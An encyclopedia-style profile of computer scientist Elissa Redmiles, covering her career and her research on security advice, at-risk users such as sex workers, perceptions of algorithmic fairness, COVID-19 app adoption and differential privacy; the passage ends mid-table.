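# Elissa Redmiles: career and research on digital safety, privacy and AI

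## Career from Maryland to Georgetown

Elissa M. Redmiles is a computer scientist at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., who studies how people make decisions about security, privacy and safety online. In her field, human-centered security, researchers study computer security by looking at what people know, want and do, as well as what the software does. They might ask why someone keeps putting off a software update, who told that person that updates matter, and how much trouble the update would cause. Redmiles brings methods from economics and the social sciences to such questions. Much of her work concerns people who face more danger online than most, particularly sex workers and, more recently, people depicted in fake nude images made with AI.

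### Doctoral years

Redmiles earned her bachelor's, master's and doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland. She had a concentration in survey methodology, according to Georgetown University's biography *Elissa Redmiles*. Survey methodology is the study of how to choose respondents and word questions so that the answers are meaningful.

Before her doctorate, Redmiles worked at IBM in marketing management and software engineering. In 2015 she held a Data Science for Social Good fellowship at the University of Chicago, in which students work on data problems for governments and nonprofits. Facebook's profile of her as a 2017 doctoral fellow, *Elissa Redmiles*, lists both the IBM work and the fellowship. By July 2015 she was presenting research with Michelle Mazurek, the Maryland computer scientist who became her adviser.

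*Elissa Redmiles* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) traces her research subject to her observation, as she started her doctorate, that few security researchers asked how a person's identity or experience might change their view of staying safe. Many researchers assumed that users failed to understand the risks, so experts had to educate them or decide for them. Her doctoral research began with how people learn about the risks in the first place.

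The result was her 2019 thesis, *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*. Mazurek directed it and chaired the committee, whose members included Ross Anderson, a founder of the economics of security, and Lorrie Cranor, a leading researcher on usable privacy. Redmiles (2019) asked how people pick up security habits outside any course or product, how the source of their education relates to what later happens to them, and whether the security advice on the web is any good. She concluded that there is far too much advice and that experts do not say which parts matter most. Two further chapters examine questions of method that matter in survey research. One compares what people report about updating their software with logs of real updates, and the other compares ways of measuring how readable a text is.

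Redmiles, Mazurek and a team of Maryland students ran an experiment that led to a three-minute "edutainment" video about software updates, which they made with George Mason University's film program.

In 2018, while still a doctoral student, Redmiles was a visiting researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany and at the University of Zurich in Switzerland. There she began to study the privacy needs of sex workers, as Gingras (2021) reported in Maryland's student newspaper. The research started as a side project to her thesis.

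### Interviews, surveys and vignettes

For the side project, an interview study, Redmiles spent several months recruiting participants in European cities where sex work is legal, leaving flyers in brothels and writing to people on message boards. Participants could talk to her anonymously over encrypted channels, and she did not ask for identifying details. A larger team then transcribed the interviews and looked for patterns. Allison McDonald, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, led the analysis.

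Interviews are good for finding dangers, or reasons for taking risks, that nobody had thought to put on a questionnaire, but not for measuring how common they are. People who answer a flyer are not a random sample of any population, and there are usually too few of them to estimate a percentage reliably.

That requires a representative survey, in which many people answer the same fixed questions and the group resembles a larger population in traits such as age, income and education. Redmiles and Mazurek used both methods in an early project. They first did a qualitative study of where people get security advice, then used the results to build a questionnaire for 526 US internet users. CPS-VO's *Understanding how Users Process Security Advice* (2017), a project report, describes this sample as nearly census-representative. With a simple random sample of that size, an estimate near 50% would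 be within about four percentage points of the true figure 19 times in 20. Matching a sample to the census does not guarantee the same accuracy, because people who agree to take surveys may differ from everyone else in ways the matching did not cover. In this field, the obvious concern is skill with computers. Surveys also record only what people report about themselves, which is why the thesis chapter comparing self-reports with update logs was useful.

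A vignette study is a survey experiment in which people judge short descriptions of situations whose details the researcher varies at random. In an invented example, half of the respondents read about a contact-tracing app that misses one exposure in ten, and the other half read an otherwise identical description of an app that misses five in ten. If 60% of the first group would install the app and 45% of the second, the 15-point gap estimates the effect of accuracy, give or take sampling error, because respondents were assigned to the two versions at random. An ordinary survey could ask people whether accuracy matters to them, and most would presumably say yes, but that would not show how much privacy they would give up to get it. *How good is good enough for COVID19 apps?* (2020), a paper that Redmiles wrote with colleagues, examines this kind of trade-off between benefits, accuracy and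 privacy.

Random variation makes the comparison fair, but someone who says yes to an imaginary app may still never install the real one. The respondents may also be atypical, so a vignette study meant to describe a whole country needs a representative sample too.

### Microsoft Research and Max Planck

In May 2019, before Redmiles had formally left Maryland, the Maryland Cybersecurity Center announced in *Redmiles Accepts Tenure-Track Faculty Position at Princeton University* (2019) that she would become an assistant professor at Princeton in fall 2020, after a one-year postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research. Princeton University reported that October, in *Board approves 15 new appointments to the faculty* (2019), that its trustees had approved the appointment.

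She took up the fellowship, but her later biographies do not list the Princeton post, and in 2020 she was on the faculty of MPI-SWS instead. Her exact starting date is uncertain. An undated item on the MPI-SWS news page *Security & Privacy* calls her a faculty member and appears between notices from January and September 2020, so she probably started by September. She stayed until she moved to Georgetown in 2023.

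At MPI-SWS she led her own research group. TU Wien's biography, *Elissa M. Redmiles*, calls it "Digital Harm", while MPI-SWS and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, in its own *Elissa M. Redmiles*, call it "Safety & Society". "Digital Harm" is probably the older name, since TU Wien lists fewer of her outside employers. According to MPI-SWS's *Groups and Researchers in this Field*, the group worked on the adoption of COVID-19 apps, what people's online accounts are worth to them, and the digital safety of sex workers.

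Oshrat Ayalon, a postdoctoral researcher at the institute, worked with Redmiles on the app project. Vaughn Hamilton, a group member, and Hanna Barakat, an intern from Brown University, worked with her on a study of how the pandemic pushed sex work online. Rivera held a visiting position in the group from 2022 to 2023, according to a curriculum vitae (Rivera, 2025), and Redmiles sat on Rivera's doctoral committee at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The COVID Adoption Project's *Meet the Team* lists app project partners outside the group at Microsoft Research and at universities in Zurich, Maryland, Michigan and Boston. John Dickerson, one of the Maryland partners, had served on Redmiles's thesis committee.

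Redmiles has also worked outside the university as a consultant and researcher for Microsoft Research, Facebook (now Meta), the World Bank, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a Washington digital rights nonprofit), and the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with academic and civil-society groups). While at Max Planck, she was chief executive of Human Computing Associates, which Dark Reading, in *Elissa M. Redmiles*, describes as a research consulting firm.

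Some of these organizations make the products she studies. Facebook gave her a doctoral fellowship and later a research award, besides the consulting work. Microsoft Research paid for the 2020 paper on COVID-19 apps. Industry funding is common in computer science, and it clearly has not kept her from awkward subjects. The bibliography dblp lists her as a co-author of the 2023 paper *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*.

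### Georgetown

Georgetown University announced in May 2022 that Redmiles would join its computer science department, and the appointment took effect in July 2023. She is the Clare Boothe Luce Assistant Professor, a position named after the American playwright and congresswoman.

Georgetown still listed her as an assistant professor in August 2026.

Redmiles is also a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. In *Elissa M. Redmiles*, the center describes her current focus as protecting people from image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without their consent. Georgetown also lists her work on tools that let people take part in decisions about privacy technology and on measuring bias in AI systems.

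| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Before the doctorate | Marketing management and software engineering roles | IBM |
| 2015 | Data Science for Social Good fellow | University of Chicago |
| Until 2019 | Doctoral student | University of Maryland |
| 2018 | Visiting researcher | MPI-SWS and University of Zurich |
| 2019–2020 | Postdoctoral researcher | Microsoft Research |
| 2020–2023 | Faculty member and research group leader | MPI-SWS |
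| Since July 2023 | Assistant professor | Georgetown University |
| Current, alongside Georgetown | Faculty associate | Berkman Klein Center, Harvard |

### Collaborators

Beyond the thesis, Mazurek helped plan the interviews with sex workers, including the protocol, and co-authored the safety study the team published in 2021.

Krishna Gummadi came from a different tradition, studying social networks and other large online systems through their data. He joined the MPI-SWS faculty in 2005 and became a director in June 2019, as MPI-SWS reported in *New faculty*. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* lists Redmiles under his group, but the record has no date and might go back to her visit as a student.

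Nina Grgić-Hlača, a computer scientist who studies how people judge algorithms, contributed the question of which facts about a person an algorithm may fairly use. Gabriel Kaptchuk, a cryptographer, was at Boston University when he joined the work on COVID-19 apps. He, Redmiles and three others later wrote about how to explain differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published statistics reveal little about any one person.

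Tadayoshi Kohno came to Georgetown from the University of Washington, where he co-directed the security and privacy research lab from 2006 to 2025, according to his website. He is known mainly for technical security research, including early demonstrations that attackers could interfere with cars and implanted heart devices. He and Redmiles were among the runners-up for the 2025 Internet Defense Prize with a study of services that use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

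### Honors

A National Science Foundation fellowship, a US National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship and the Facebook fellowship supported Redmiles's doctorate. In 2018 she received the John Karat Usable Privacy and Security Student Research Award, which recognizes mentoring and service to the field as well as research. Mazurek nominated her, according to the University of Maryland's *Elissa Redmiles receives John Karat Usable Privacy and Security Student Research Award*. USENIX's *Call for Nominations* for the 2020 award lists Yasemin Acar of Leibniz University Hannover as the other 2018 winner.

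On her page, *Elissa M. Redmiles*, Redmiles lists three distinguished paper awards from the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main computer security conferences, for 2018, 2020 and 2021. *"It's stressful having all these phones"*, the interview study with sex workers by McDonald, Catherine Barwulor, Mazurek, Florian Schaub and Redmiles, won the 2021 award. She also lists two honorable mentions, in 2022 and 2023, from CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. These awards suggest that both fields value her work, though researchers who move between disciplines can easily end up established in neither.

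Google gave Redmiles a Research Scholar award in 2022 for work on matching technical privacy protections to users' concerns. The program makes unrestricted gifts of up to $60,000, which a faculty member can receive only once.

Redmiles received the 2024 Outstanding Early-Career Researcher Award from SIGSAC, the Association for Computing Machinery's security group, which is part of the field's technical mainstream. According to Georgetown University's *Elissa Redmiles Earns Recognition for Pioneering Socio-Technical Security Research*, the award recognized her contributions to socio-technical security, the study of how technology and social factors interact. This area is close to what others call human-centered security.

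In September 2025 MIT Technology Review put Redmiles on its annual list of 35 innovators under 35. The magazine chose from 420 nominees from about 40 countries, according to Georgetown University's *Elissa Redmiles Selected as One of MIT Technology Review's 2025 Innovators*. It cited her new ways of bringing human experience into technical design, her guidance for governments on COVID-19 apps, and her work against image-based sexual abuse. Redmiles said that much of what the magazine honored was "work that others saw as risky".

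## Security choices and unequal protection

Redmiles has argued that people often weigh security against other things they need, such as time, money or physical safety. A refusal that looks careless to an expert may therefore be sensible for the person refusing. Her argument differs from the belief she encountered as a new doctoral student, that users simply fail to understand the risks.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research had already argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are acting entirely rationally, because the effort of following it outweighs the average harm from attacks. But his argument was theoretical, and he did not observe users making these choices.

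Users who make insecure choices may be irrational, uninformed or constrained. Irrational users know the risks and drawbacks of their options and still pick the one that leaves them worse off. Uninformed users would choose differently if they knew more, so they are the only group that would gain much from security education. Constrained users know enough, but the protection is out of their reach or would mean giving up something they need more. In a 2011 experiment by Nicolas Christin and colleagues, 43% of participants were willing to run an unknown program on their computers for a dollar, and any of the three descriptions might fit them.

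### A bank account with known risks

In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested whether people's security choices respond to costs and risks when real money is at stake. They recruited 150 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site where people do small tasks for pay, and built a website that worked like a bank account.

Each participant opened an account and chose a password. Some started with $5 and had to log in once a day to keep it. Others started with $1 and earned another dollar with each daily login, up to $5. Participants then read how likely they were to be "hacked" (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of the hacking two-factor authentication would prevent (50% or 90%). They decided whether to turn it on, which would require them to enter a code from a text message as well as the password. Everyone knew that the hackers were imaginary.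 Every evening, a script drew random numbers to decide which accounts to empty. After five days participants kept what was left, and five days later they could play again under newly drawn conditions. The first game was completed by 125 people and the second by 107.

Redmiles and colleagues counted a choice as rational if it matched this comparison:

- Benefit of the codes = share of hacking prevented × chance of being hacked × $5
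- Cost of the codes = time spent on them × $4.97 an hour, the average MTurk wage

For someone with a 20% chance of being hacked, codes that halve the risk are worth 0.5 × 0.2 × $5, or 50 cents. By the paper's figures, setting up the codes took about 6.5 cents' worth of time and each login about 3.9 cents' worth. Setup and five logins therefore cost about 26 cents, so this person should turn the codes on. With a 1% chance of being hacked, the benefit falls to 2.5 cents and the codes are not worth using. The researchers had no times to measure for people who declined the codes, so they assumed double the average cost. That raises the cost to 52 cents, slightly more than the benefit in the 20% case, so whether people at intermediate risk should use the codes depends a good deal on how one values their time.

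| Risk setting | Rational choices, first game | Rational choices, second game |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 33% | 46% |
| Medium | 48% | 58% |
| Highest | 63% | 75% |
| All participants | 48% | 58% |

The overall figures are weaker evidence that users choose rationally than they appear, because tossing a coin would also get about half of these yes-or-no choices right. In the lowest-risk setting the codes were never worth the trouble, so the two-thirds who chose badly there must have turned them on. They were too careful, contrary to the dancing-pigs story. But this is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, that people who read of a higher risk were more likely to turn the codes on. That result comes from a statistical model of everyone's first choice and is probably more reliable.

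People who had been slow to log in during the first game were also less likely to use the codes in the second. Habit was by far the best predictor. What people had done in the first game explained about 35% of the variation in the second. Adding their login and sign-up times raised this to 52%, and adding the stated risks and other conditions raised it to 61%. Redmiles and colleagues call such users boundedly rational, meaning that they consider some but not all of the costs and risks.

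The experiment told all participants the odds of being hacked, so ignorance of the risk could not explain their choices. Outside the experiment, hardly anyone knows those odds, and the stakes are rarely as clear as $5. The comparison also leaves out harm to other people, such as malicious email sent from a hijacked account.

Redmiles and colleagues then imagined MTurk itself offering the codes, with a quarter of workers facing a 20% yearly risk of hacking and the rest 1%. If everyone used them, each 1,000 workers would spend $275 worth of time a week to avoid $148 in losses. If only those who stood to gain used them, the total would fall to $32 worth of time to avoid $128 in losses. The researchers chose the risks arbitrarily, so the dollar amounts mean little, but the example shows why they favor advice tailored to each person's risks and costs.

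### Income, education and advice

*Where is the Digital Divide?* (Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek, 2017) tested whether poorer and less educated people fare worse online. It used a telephone survey of 3,000 people in the United States, which a polling firm had carried out in late 2015 for the research institute Data & Society. The firm called landlines and mobile phones at random and oversampled people of low socioeconomic status. The margin of error for the whole population was 2.7 percentage points. Respondents reported whether they had ever had personal information stolen, had an account taken over, fallen for a scam, lost a job or other opportunity because of something online, or found that someone had posted about them without their consent.

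About 49% reported at least one of these experiences. Income made no detectable difference, but unexpectedly, people with a bachelor's degree were more likely to report a bad experience than people without one (53% versus 47%). The gap was wider for stolen information (32% versus 20%).

Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to have turned to a co-worker for advice (26% against 15%) or to a website (21% against 11%). The odds of a bad experience were 85% higher for people who took advice from friends and 92% higher for people who took it from websites. Once the researchers put advice and education into the same model, education no longer had a significant effect. People may look for advice only after something has gone wrong, so these results don't show that advice causes harm. Redmiles and colleagues suspect that each contributes to the other.

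Reported harm is also an imperfect measure of actual harm. People cannot report a theft they never notice, and the survey counted a trivial loss the same as the loss of a month's rent. Data & Society's own report, Mary Madden's *Privacy, Security, and Digital Inequality* (2017), found that most people in households earning under $20,000 a year were acutely aware of digital privacy harms, but many said it would be difficult to get the tools and strategies that could protect them. Telling them about the dangers again would not help much.

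### Too much advice

Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, examined the advice itself. They asked 50 crowdworkers what they would type into a search engine to learn about security, and collected the top 20 Google results for each query. They added pages that security researchers, university IT staff and librarians recommended. After they removed advertisements and irrelevant pages, 614 documents remained, containing 374 different instructions for ordinary users. A panel of 1,586 people, matched to the US population, judged how easy the instructions were to carry out and how well they could understand the documents. Forty-one professional security experts judged whether the instructions would work.

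Most of the advice did well. Users gave only 49 of the 374 instructions the worst rating on any of the four measures of how doable they were, and experts considered 89% effective. But neither group had a clear set of priorities. Experts placed 118 instructions among the top five things a user should do, and users placed 146 among their own top three. The study's design may have inflated these numbers, because each expert rated 38 instructions on average and none rated the full list. Still, US government websites alone offered 205 pieces of advice, far more than anyone will follow.

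Some experts were also out of date. All three who rated the advice not to change a password unless it has been compromised called that advice harmful, though the US standards agency NIST now recommends it.

Security advice is also often hard to read. Redmiles and colleagues tested this by asking readers to fill in words missing from passages. Documents about passwords, the most common topic, scored below 50% on average, a level at which most readers struggle. An earlier analysis of 1,878 documents, *First Steps Toward Measuring the Readability of Security Advice* (2018), used a standard readability formula and found that fewer than a quarter were as easy to read as *Reader's Digest*. In her thesis, Redmiles argued that the volume of advice most burdens users with the fewest resources. This is plausible, since sorting through hundreds of instructions takes time and reading skill, but the telephone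 survey found no matching gap in reported harm.

### People with more to lose

Averages can hide the people an attack would hurt most. Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021) define at-risk users in *SoK* as people who face heightened digital threats because of their activities, identity, location or relationships. Examples include journalists, refugees and people leaving an abusive partner. Many at-risk users know the danger very well, so they are a good test of the idea that ignorance keeps people from protecting themselves.

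In *It's stressful having all these phones*, McDonald, Barwulor and colleagues (2021) interviewed 29 sex workers in Germany and Switzerland and surveyed 65 in those countries and the United Kingdom. The team hired a sex worker to review the study materials. Participants described stalking, blackmail, theft of their photos and the danger of being exposed to their families, but few used security software.

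| Practice | Share of survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Using a false name or otherwise concealing information from clients | 77% |
| Telling someone about an appointment and checking in | 68% |
| Keeping separate accounts or devices for work | 66% |
| Gathering information about clients before meeting | 51% |
| Hiding the face or tattoos in photos | 46% |
| Tightening privacy and security settings | 35% |
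| Encrypted messaging | 32% |
| VPN (hides the user's location from websites) | 14% |
| Encrypted email | 9% |
| Tor (a network for anonymous browsing) | 9% |
| Password manager | 8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 5% |

Participants' broad idea of safety largely explains this. Besides physical safety and privacy, it included financial security, clear boundaries, respect, legality and contact with other sex workers, and a tool that helps with one can hinder another. One participant gave up a VPN partly because a British advertising site required visitors to connect from within the UK. The same person stopped blurring their face in photos, although they knew this was less safe, because the editing was tiring and clients respond to faces. German law requires websites to list the operator's real name and address, so a sex worker who advertises on a personal site must reveal both, break the law or find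 a way around it. One participant had helped set up a service that let colleagues use a union's address instead.

Encrypted apps also require the client to use them. One survey respondent would gladly have used Signal, encrypted email and cryptocurrency, but noted that they only work if customers take part. McDonald and colleagues add that clients may lack the skill or interest. A worker who insists on these tools may therefore lose the booking, so workers who see the same danger may choose differently depending on how much they need the money. Several participants explained that financial security let them turn away clients who made them feel unsafe.

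Not all of these choices seem carefully weighed or rational, though. One participant was angry with themselves for using a personal phone to log in to a sex-work advertising site, a kind of lapse they believed could get them killed or deported. Others felt that someone determined to find them would succeed whatever precautions they took. The percentages come from 65 volunteers in countries where their work is legal, so they may be quite different elsewhere.

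### Who answers the surveys

The worry about respondents' computer skills is greatest for paid online surveys, on which much security research relies. For *How Well Do My Results Generalize?*, Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek (2019) put the same questions to 480 MTurk workers, for about $500, and to 428 members of a web panel matched to the census, for $1,500. They compared the answers with 3,000 telephone interviews from 2015, which had cost about $80,000. The questions covered what people did online, where they got advice, whether they felt they knew enough to protect themselves, and what had gone wrong for them.

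MTurk workers' answers were reasonably close to those of the general population for people aged 18 to 49 and for people with at least some college education. Among people aged 50 and over, MTurk workers differed from the general population on everything except sources of advice. MTurk had too few people with a high school education or less to compare, and those on the web panel differed from the telephone sample on ten questions. Redmiles and colleagues estimated that most existing security studies represent about 40% of Americans poorly.

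MTurk differed on 14 questions, and giving more weight to underrepresented groups only reduced that number to 11. In a 2017 version of the work, *How Well Do My Results Generalize?*, the researchers suspected that the real difference was internet skill. If so, giving more weight to older MTurk workers would just amplify the answers of older people who are good with computers.

This limits the bank experiment in particular. Only about one in ten of its participants was 50 or older, and 13% had no education beyond high school. The advice study, which used a web panel, may have the same problem, but the telephone survey on income and education does not.

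Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, compared 800 MTurk workers with 4,272 people in a representative Pew Research Center survey. The MTurk answers no longer matched those of younger or college-educated Americans, even after the researchers removed the 39% of responses that failed attention checks and weighted the rest. Automated accounts, which became common on MTurk around March 2018, may be part of the reason. Answers from Prolific, a newer site built for research, were more representative on experiences and opinions but not on knowledge of privacy and security.

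### How firm the evidence on inequality is

In *SoK (or SoLK?)* (2024), Wei, Mink and colleagues, including Redmiles and Kohno, surveyed 151 papers on how gender, culture and other social factors relate to security behavior, and reviewed 47 of them closely. "SoK" is the field's usual label for a "systematization of knowledge", and the added L stands for "lack of". The evidence for Redmiles's own findings on inequality also has gaps. Her best-supported finding is that education correlates with where people get advice, which her team found in its earlier census-matched survey and again in the telephone interviews. The finding that less educated people suffer no more harm rests on one survey, which relied on people recognizing and remembering the harm. None of these studies directly tested the argument that bad advice hurts the poorest most.

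Better measurement would connect people's demographic traits with what actually happens to them. *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity* (2026), a systematic review of methods for measuring how exposed people are to attack, separates studies of self-reported behavior from studies of observed behavior. Two of the studies it lists, from 2015 and 2018, consider age, gender and education but rely on self-reports, while two others, from 2017 and 2019, use observed behavior but don't consider age or education.

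## How people judge algorithms and privacy technology

People cannot always choose whether to accept a system's drawbacks. A defendant, for instance, has no say over the software a judge consults when deciding bail. Redmiles has used surveys and vignette studies to find out when people consider such software fair and what would persuade them to trust a system with their data.

### What people count as fair

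Perceived fairness is whether people think a decision procedure is fair. A formal fairness criterion is a mathematical test of the procedure whose result doesn't depend on what people think. One such test, demographic parity, requires the same share of favorable decisions in every group. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. Software that predicted this perfectly would flag 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, so it would fail demographic parity. To pass, it would have to misclassify some people. Accuracy and demographic parity therefore conflict in this case, and mathematics can't determine which should take priority.

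Redmiles co-wrote *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), which examined what people consider fair. Most research on fair algorithms in the 2010s started instead from a definition of fairness. The paper's example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that used defendants' answers to a long questionnaire to predict their risk of criminal activity. US courts used it to help decide on bail, sentences and parole.

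The main survey had 576 US respondents, of whom 196 were MTurk workers and 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the census. They read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a program to help decide whom to release on bail. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated how fair it was to use each of ten inputs to the program, such as the defendant's criminal record or school grades. They also rated each input on eight properties, which the researchers had drawn from law, philosophy and social science.

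| Property of the input | Change in the odds of a "fair" judgment for each extra point |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| Can cause the defendant to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Possible to assess reliably | × 1.27 |
| Within the person's control | × 1.18 |
| Results from belonging to a protected group | × 1.03 (not significant) |
| Private | × 0.95 |
| Using it can harm protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
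| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |

Nearly all the MTurk workers thought it fair to use the current charges (95%) and the defendant's own criminal history (94%). Majorities called five of the ten inputs unfair, ranging from 51% for attitudes toward crime to 71% for education and behavior at school. None of the five is a trait such as race or gender, so checking only for discrimination could miss what bothered people about them.

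Using only a person's ratings of the eight properties, a single statistical model predicted whether that person would call an input fair. It was right 88% of the time for the MTurk workers and 87% for the panel. Always guessing "fair" would have been right for only about 57% of the MTurk judgments.

Ratings of school behavior show how the model works. About 29% of MTurk workers rated this input fair or neutral, and the model counts both as fair, so the odds of a fair rating are 29 to 71, or 0.41. If one person has those odds, a second person who rates relevance one point higher and everything else the same has odds of 0.41 × 2.47, or 1.01, which is about a 50% chance of calling the input fair. If the second person also rates the danger of a vicious cycle one point higher, the odds fall to 1.01 × 0.84, or 0.85, and the chance falls to 46%.

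Respondents disagreed most about causes, such as whether an input makes someone breach bail. But one set of weights predicted most respondents' fairness judgments well, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason about fairness similarly and mainly disagree about the facts.

This conclusion is probably too strong. Asking whether an input is "relevant for making this decision" is nearly the same as asking whether it is fair to use, and relevance has by far the largest weight. People who dislike an input may also rate it worse on every other property. The researchers found that a separate group, who were never asked about fairness, gave similar property ratings overall. That makes a general shift in the ratings unlikely, but it can't show that each person formed a view of the properties before judging fairness.

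### Who disagrees with whom

In a follow-up survey, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 Americans on Prolific to rate the fairness of using eight inputs in bail decisions, this time including age, gender and race (*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2022). Political leaning mattered most. Each step toward the conservative end of a five-step scale added 0.24 points to the average fairness rating, or nearly a full point from very liberal to very conservative. Liberals and conservatives still ranked the inputs in almost the same order. Respondents' age, gender, race and education made no detectable difference to the average rating.

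People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanors 0.7 points lower. Only about 48 respondents had attended one, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The follow-up did not measure the eight properties, so it could not test the 2018 explanation. Conservatives may disagree with others about the facts, seeing a juvenile record as more a matter of choice, or they may agree on the facts but weigh them differently.

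Michele Albach and James Wright later extended the 2018 study to six kinds of decision, including loans and child protection, and found that people's judgments were mostly consistent across them. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, Srivastava and colleagues found that demographic parity was the formal fairness criterion that best matched users' judgments, but that people cared more about accuracy than equality when the stakes were high. The match with demographic parity seems at odds with the small weight that the 2018 respondents gave to harm to protected groups. One likely reason is that the 2018 survey asked about a program's inputs, whereas demographic parity concerns its results.

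People also care about things neither approach covers, such as how open the process is, whether they can contest a decision, and whether a human oversees it, according to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). The evidence comes mostly from the United States. Of the 39 studies in the systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), 23 took place there alone, and 11 concerned criminal justice.

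No survey can settle what is fair, because a majority may approve of a procedure that wrongs a minority. The low weight respondents gave to harm to protected groups is an uncomfortable example. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accept this. They aim to describe what people believe, do not claim that the shared way of reasoning is "objectively true", and expect it to vary between societies. Their best reply is that if people mainly disagree about facts, better evidence could resolve much of the dispute.

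That is a good reason to run such surveys. But the 2018 paper also suggests applying the shared way of reasoning to the facts to reach "consensus fairness judgments". The objection still holds there, since the weights would come from majority opinion. The 2022 recommendation is that bodies overseeing algorithms should include people with different politics and people who have lived through the decisions in question. This is easier to defend because it does not require the majority to be right.

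### COVID-19 apps

Contact-tracing apps are of little use unless many people install them, so public opinion affects how well they work. For *How good is good enough for COVID19 apps?*, Redmiles and her coauthors surveyed 4,615 Americans. Between 70% and 80% said they would install an app that was perfectly private, perfectly accurate or both. In earlier polls that didn't specify privacy or accuracy, 50–60% said they would install one.

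Missed exposures put people off more than false alarms or possible privacy leaks did. Respondents were more comfortable with a possible leak to a government-verified nonprofit than to the government, a technology company or their employer. Only 23% would install an app that might reveal their location to their employer.

In a second survey, of 3,826 MTurk workers, the researchers varied the numbers describing an app, such as whether it caught 10, 50 or 90 of every 100 exposures. Each additional exposure caught raised the odds of installing by about 1%, and each 1% reduction in infections raised them by about 5%. Most respondents were willing to install an app that improved either measure by at least half.

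The paper treats fewer infections as a benefit to public health and more warnings as a benefit to the individual. But the question about infections compared app users with non-users, so a selfish respondent had just as much reason to care about the answer. The survey therefore can't show how much people would do for others.

As the researchers expected, far fewer people installed the real apps. *Field Evidence of the Effects of Privacy, Data Transparency, and Pro-social Appeals* (Dooley, Turjeman and colleagues, 2022) reports that typical adoption was closer to 10%, with the highest rates around 30%. To test real behavior, the team, which included Redmiles, worked with the state of Louisiana in February 2021 to run 14 versions of a Google ad for the state's app, CovidDefense. Google showed the ads about 7 million times, and people clicked on them 28,026 times.

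Half of the ads began "Reduce COVID infections" and the other half "Get notified of COVID exposure". People clicked on the first version, which appealed to the common good, in 0.46% of displays, compared with 0.34% for the second.

The effect of privacy statements depended on which appeal they accompanied. With the common-good appeal, each of three privacy statements raised the odds of a click by 11% to 20%. With the personal appeal, "App data stays on your device" cut the odds by 38%, and the other two had no clear effect. A plain statement of what the app collected lowered the odds by 9% with the common-good appeal and raised them by 8% with the personal one. Men's responses accounted for most of these differences.

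The experiment only partly supports the surveys. Privacy and benefits affected what people did as well as what they said. But in the surveys more privacy made an app more attractive, while in the field a reassuring sentence could drive people away, perhaps because it reminded them of a risk they had not been thinking about. The ads differed only in wording, and the researchers could not see who went on to install the app. Dooley's January 2022 thesis proposal, *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, still listed a direct comparison between the ad results and people's stated preferences as future work with Redmiles.

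### Differential privacy and epsilon

Users can usually see who provides an app, but not how likely it is to leak their data. Redmiles pointed out in *User Concerns & Tradeoffs in Technology-Facilitated Contact Tracing* (2020) that they then rely on their own expectations, which may be wrong. This is a particular problem for differential privacy, a hard-to-explain technique that the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have all used.

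In differential privacy, a number called epsilon (ε) limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result:

- Probability of a result with one person's data ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result if that person's data were different

One person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^epsilon, where e is about 2.72. That limit is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1 and about 148 when epsilon is 5, so an epsilon of 5 gives much weaker protection.

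Suppose 40 of 100 people have an illness, and a researcher wants to estimate that number. Each person's phone reports the truth with 75% probability and the opposite otherwise. An ill person is then three times as likely as a healthy one to send a "yes", so e^ε is 3 and epsilon is about 1.1. A single "yes" doesn't prove that the sender is ill. On average, the researcher will receive 45 "yes" answers, 30 from ill people and 15 from healthy ones. Doubling that count and subtracting 50 removes the average effect of the noise and gives 40. In any one survey, the estimate will typically be off by about nine people.

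This example uses the local model, in which each person's device adds noise to the data before sending them. In the central model, an organization collects the true answers and adds noise only to what it publishes. With the same epsilon, the published total would typically be off by only about one person, but the true answers would be in a database that a hacker could steal.

Choosing epsilon is difficult even for specialists. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) write in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* that there was no standard way to do it as of July 2026. They propose that an organization first decide the highest odds it will accept of an attacker learning something sensitive, then calculate epsilon from that limit.

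### What users expect

For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles ran two surveys with a total of 2,424 MTurk workers. Respondents imagined sharing either their salary with a pay-transparency project or their medical records with a research nonprofit. In the first survey, they chose which possible leaks they would want to understand better before deciding whether to share.

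| Who or what might reveal the data | Respondents who cared | Typical local model | Typical central model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other organizations that receive the data | 60% | Protected | Exposed |
| The organization collecting it | 55% | Protected | Exposed |
| Hackers | 52% | Protected | Exposed |
| A data analyst at the organization | 44% | Protected | Exposed |
| Published charts | 41% | Protected | Protected |
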